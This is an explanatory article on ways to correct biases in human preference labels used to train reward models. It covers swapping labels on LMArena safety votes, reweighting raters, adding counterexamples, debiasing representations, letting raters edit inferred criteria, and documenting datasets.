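The most direct remedy is to change the labels. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena's votes against refusals. One WIMHF feature is strongest when one answer refuses a toxic request and the other produces unsafe content. They swapped the winner and the loser in the pairs with the largest values of this feature, up to 1,000 pairs. They then trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the LMArena data with and without the swaps.

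The researchers tested these reward models on RewardBench 2. Guessing would score 25% on its safety questions. The model trained on the original votes scored only 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The model trained with 1,000 pairs swapped scored 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points, which the paper reports as 37%. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

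The experiment shows how much a few well-chosen labels can matter, since the two LMArena releases held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions. A score within the confidence interval means that the test detected no loss in general performance, but there could still have been one. The researchers tested only one small reward model, and they measured safety from its scores, not from the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

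A developer who copies the method could label the refusal as the winner in every selected pair instead of swapping the labels, because a swap makes the refusal the loser in any pair where the voter had already chosen it. The developer should also check whether the new reward model favours refusing harmless requests.

The same swaps changed the ranking of language models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. LMArena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a gain of 112 points turns an even match into a 66% chance of winning.

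In these votes, users chose the answer that gave them what they had asked for, so the votes were not mistakes in the usual sense. A developer may have good reasons to override that preference, but the corrected labels then reflect the developer's safety policy rather than what LMArena's users wanted.

### Filtering and reweighting raters

A developer can instead leave the labels unchanged but give some of them less influence by multiplying each label's loss by a weight. HelpSteer2 did this, weighting the loss by strength of preference.

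Suppose 20 of 100 raters skim and choose the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, while the other 80 split evenly. The longer answer wins 56% of the votes. Halving the weight of the skimmers' votes reduces this to 53%, and removing them reduces it to 50%. But if all 100 raters each chose the longer answer 56% of the time, reweighting them would not change the result.

The developer also has to identify the right labels. If most raters skim, a filter based on agreement with the majority will remove the careful raters. Ghafouri and colleagues propose handling inconsistent responses according to their cause. They would exclude or downweight responses that reflect no real preference, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and fix the task or screen raters when the measurement failed. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

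Weights can also correct for differences between the mix of raters and the mix of users. Suppose people under 30 provided 900 of 1,000 labels but make up half of a product's users. Giving each of their labels a weight of 0.56 and each of the others a weight of 5 makes the two groups count equally. This reduces precision, because the effective number of labels falls to (Σw)²/Σw², or about 360. The correction also works only if the older raters are typical of older users, which weighting can't ensure.

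When raters differ in taste, a developer may be able to model their individual preferences instead of choosing between them. Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to the less active raters in Community Alignment, then gave each more active rater a personal coefficient for how much they preferred prose to lists. They estimated it from 1 to 16 of the rater's conversations. With 16, the AUC for predicting the rater's other choices rose by 1.1%, which is a small gain but came from personalising a single attribute. The researchers personalised only formatting because adapting to political views could create echo chambers.

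### Adding counterexamples

Counterexamples weaken an association without changing any original label. For example, to reduce a preference for jargon, a developer adds jargon to a losing answer and keeps it labeled as the loser. The label remains correct if the jargon doesn't improve the answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this remedy in the retraining described earlier. Averaged over their five features, it reduced the reward models' disagreement with people's majority vote from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also cut the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the version with the feature from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' overall rates therefore moved closer to people's, but their agreement on individual choices improved much less. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The same treatment can make agreement worse when a model didn't overvalue the feature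 to begin with, as in the earlier results for lists and sycophancy.

The number of counterexamples therefore matters. Lists had a 65.5% win rate in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training data, so in 1,000 pairs where only one answer has a list, the list would win 655 times and lose 345 times. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would make wins and losses equal, and adding 500 would reduce the list's share of wins to 44%. If people find lists useful, even adding 310 removes a legitimate preference. Counterexamples can also influence training more than ordinary pairs because their pattern is so clear. A developer should therefore measure their effect instead of relying on the count.

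*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a check on the rewritten answers. For each bias it finds in a reward model, it takes 500 pairs and has GPT-4o add the unwanted attribute to the losing answer while preserving its quality as far as possible. A separate GPT-4o call then checks the rewrite, with the two answers in random order. The final training sets had between 1,056 and 1,622 pairs. The check is useful because a rewrite can accidentally improve the losing answer. However, GPT-4o may share some of the biases the method is meant to remove, so a developer could have people check a random sample.

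### Separating the attribute inside the reward model

A developer can also try to stop the reward model from using an attribute. One approach is to give length its own term during training:

P(A preferred) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ·Δlength)

After training, the developer drops the length term and uses only the quality score, q. This resembles LMArena's style control, but q comes from a model that takes the whole answer as input and can still learn to reward length. So training needs a further constraint to keep length out of q.

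*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematics problems, this model's scores varied less with answer length than those of competing models, which tended to penalise longer answers.

Several methods of this kind have faced a similar artificial test, in which researchers add the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training answers:

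- *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) made the phrase a sign of a correct answer in a set of 1,727 examples, and added HH-RLHF to provide enough training data. Its corrected reward models led to fewer responses containing the phrase.
- *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) varied how reliably the phrase accompanied correct answers. An ordinary reward model's worst accuracy was 47%, slightly below that of a random one. The corrected model stayed within 5 points of one trained without the phrase.
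- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added the phrase to as many as 40% of the responses in HelpSteer3's training data in one setting. The ordinary reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples.

HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF contain real human labels, but the researchers added the bias themselves, so they knew that the phrase was irrelevant and exactly where it occurred. Length and agreement are harder to remove because they are sometimes part of what makes an answer good.

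Correcting for a real preference can make a reward model worse at predicting human choices. This happened in experiments by Bu and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, both when the researchers balanced the training data for length and when they gave length and quality separate outputs. Suppressing one attribute can also shift training towards another, so the developer still has to test the resulting language model.

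Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to prevent amplification without removing any preference. They use GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or conciseness, probably explain each label, then keep the mix of features constant as the language model trains on its own new answers. On a benchmark that corrects for length, their method gained 2.11 percentage points more than ordinary repeated training. It also reduced length bias, although they hadn't designed it to. The original labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would preserve human raters' preferences.

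### Letting people edit the inferred criteria

All these remedies leave the decision to the developer. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct those inferences.

The method starts with a short list of possible criteria. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, suspense and humour. The model then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers find the direction in the options' embeddings that best matches each one.

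After a participant chooses between two options, the interface shows the three dimensions on which they differ most and what the choice seems to imply about each. Some participants could keep or remove each inference. Others could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then estimate the participant's weights, θ, by minimising

choice loss + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

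The first term measures how poorly the weights fit the choices, and the second penalizes large weights. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the values implied by the participant's edits. A larger μ gives the edits more influence.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices that weren't used to train the model.

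| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding "keep or remove" edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures for edits are gains beyond those from the named dimensions. All the changes except the −0.7 were statistically significant. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which suggests they could be useful when each rater labels only a few pairs.

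In every condition, including the one where edits didn't improve accuracy, participants preferred the summaries that took their edits into account. So people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it explains their choices.

Predictive accuracy is also an awkward measure when the aim is to remove a hidden criterion. Suppose length influences a rater, who sees the model's inference "prefers longer answers" and deletes it. The edited model may then predict the rater's next choices less accurately, even though it better reflects how the rater wants to judge. To compare the original and edited models, a developer would have to check which model's choices the rater endorses after careful reading.

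The researchers haven't tested the editing with raters of AI answers. They generated 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three domains. The dimensions also overlapped more than in those domains. A rater could correct a mistaken inference about structure, but many other differences between the answers would have no label to edit.

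### The case for leaving the votes alone

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Termignon and colleagues expect answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or have more emoji to have an advantage even when the information is similar. They also acknowledge that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

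The team argues that many such effects reflect ordinary human judgement, not labelling errors, and are hard to remove during collection. It publishes the data so that researchers can study the effects and develop corrections afterwards. The argument is stronger for a website where unpaid visitors ask whatever they like than for a paid project, which can balance its answer pairs and require raters to check facts.

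Open data also limits the power of whoever makes the corrections. Movva and colleagues classify votes for unsafe content as misaligned, and many people would agree when a request is toxic. Classifying LMArena users' preference for answers with sexual descriptions as misaligned is more debatable, because some of those answers may be fiction that an adult requested. A developer could use the same technique to reverse any preference they dislike.

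The votes against sustainability advice in Community Alignment show how correcting labels could go wrong. Raters probably objected because the advice was irrelevant, but a developer who cares about the environment might see the effect of −34 points, assume that raters are prejudiced, and reverse the labels. Training on the reversed labels would make the reward model favour irrelevant advice, and the developer's preference would replace the raters' reasonable one.

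Training on LMArena's original votes produces a reward model that favours unsafe answers, so leaving the votes alone isn't neutral either. It affects people who later use the language model and took no part in the vote. The best compromise is to publish the original labels and make each correction separately, with a stated reason. Correcting a vote for a false answer requires evidence about the facts. Overriding a vote for an unsafe answer is a policy decision, and the developer should describe it as one. Differences in taste usually need no correction, although the developer still has to decide whose taste a model should follow by default.

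### What a dataset should publish

Other researchers can check these decisions only if the dataset contains enough information. Ghafouri and colleagues tested PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing data that the tests need. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin) proposes comparing preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content, but a dataset also needs a record of how its developer collected it.

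| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full instructions, including examples and later changes | Tell stated criteria from hidden ones |
| How the project recruited, trained and paid raters, and their broad backgrounds | Compare groups and judge whether the raters resemble the intended users |
| Which models wrote the answers, with what prompts and settings, and how the project paired them | See which attributes could vary and which ones track a particular model |
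| Every individual label, with a code for the rater and any ties, skips or strength ratings | Allow for clustering, study disagreement and test filters |
| The time each judgement took, the order of the answers and any repeated items | Look for skimming, position bias and inconsistency |
| The effect of each measured attribute, with its controls and confidence interval | Anticipate what a reward model may learn |
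| Every corrected label beside the original, with the reason | Undo the correction or try another |

compar:IA shows why details about the answers matter. Its open models initially ran without system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, while commercial models usually came with their own. Some hosting companies may also have run compressed versions of models without saying so. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake an effect of the setup for a preference between models.

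Publishing more about raters can conflict with privacy. compar:IA requires no account and collects no information about age, education or profession, so nobody can use its data to compare such groups or correct for an unrepresentative audience. It also withholds about 5% of conversations from its open datasets because they may contain personal data. A random code for each rater would let researchers group a person's votes without identifying them. But the codes would also link each person's prompts, and a long series of prompts could reveal someone's identity even if no single prompt did. A project could avoid this by publishing the codes with the votes and measured attributes, but without the text of the prompts.
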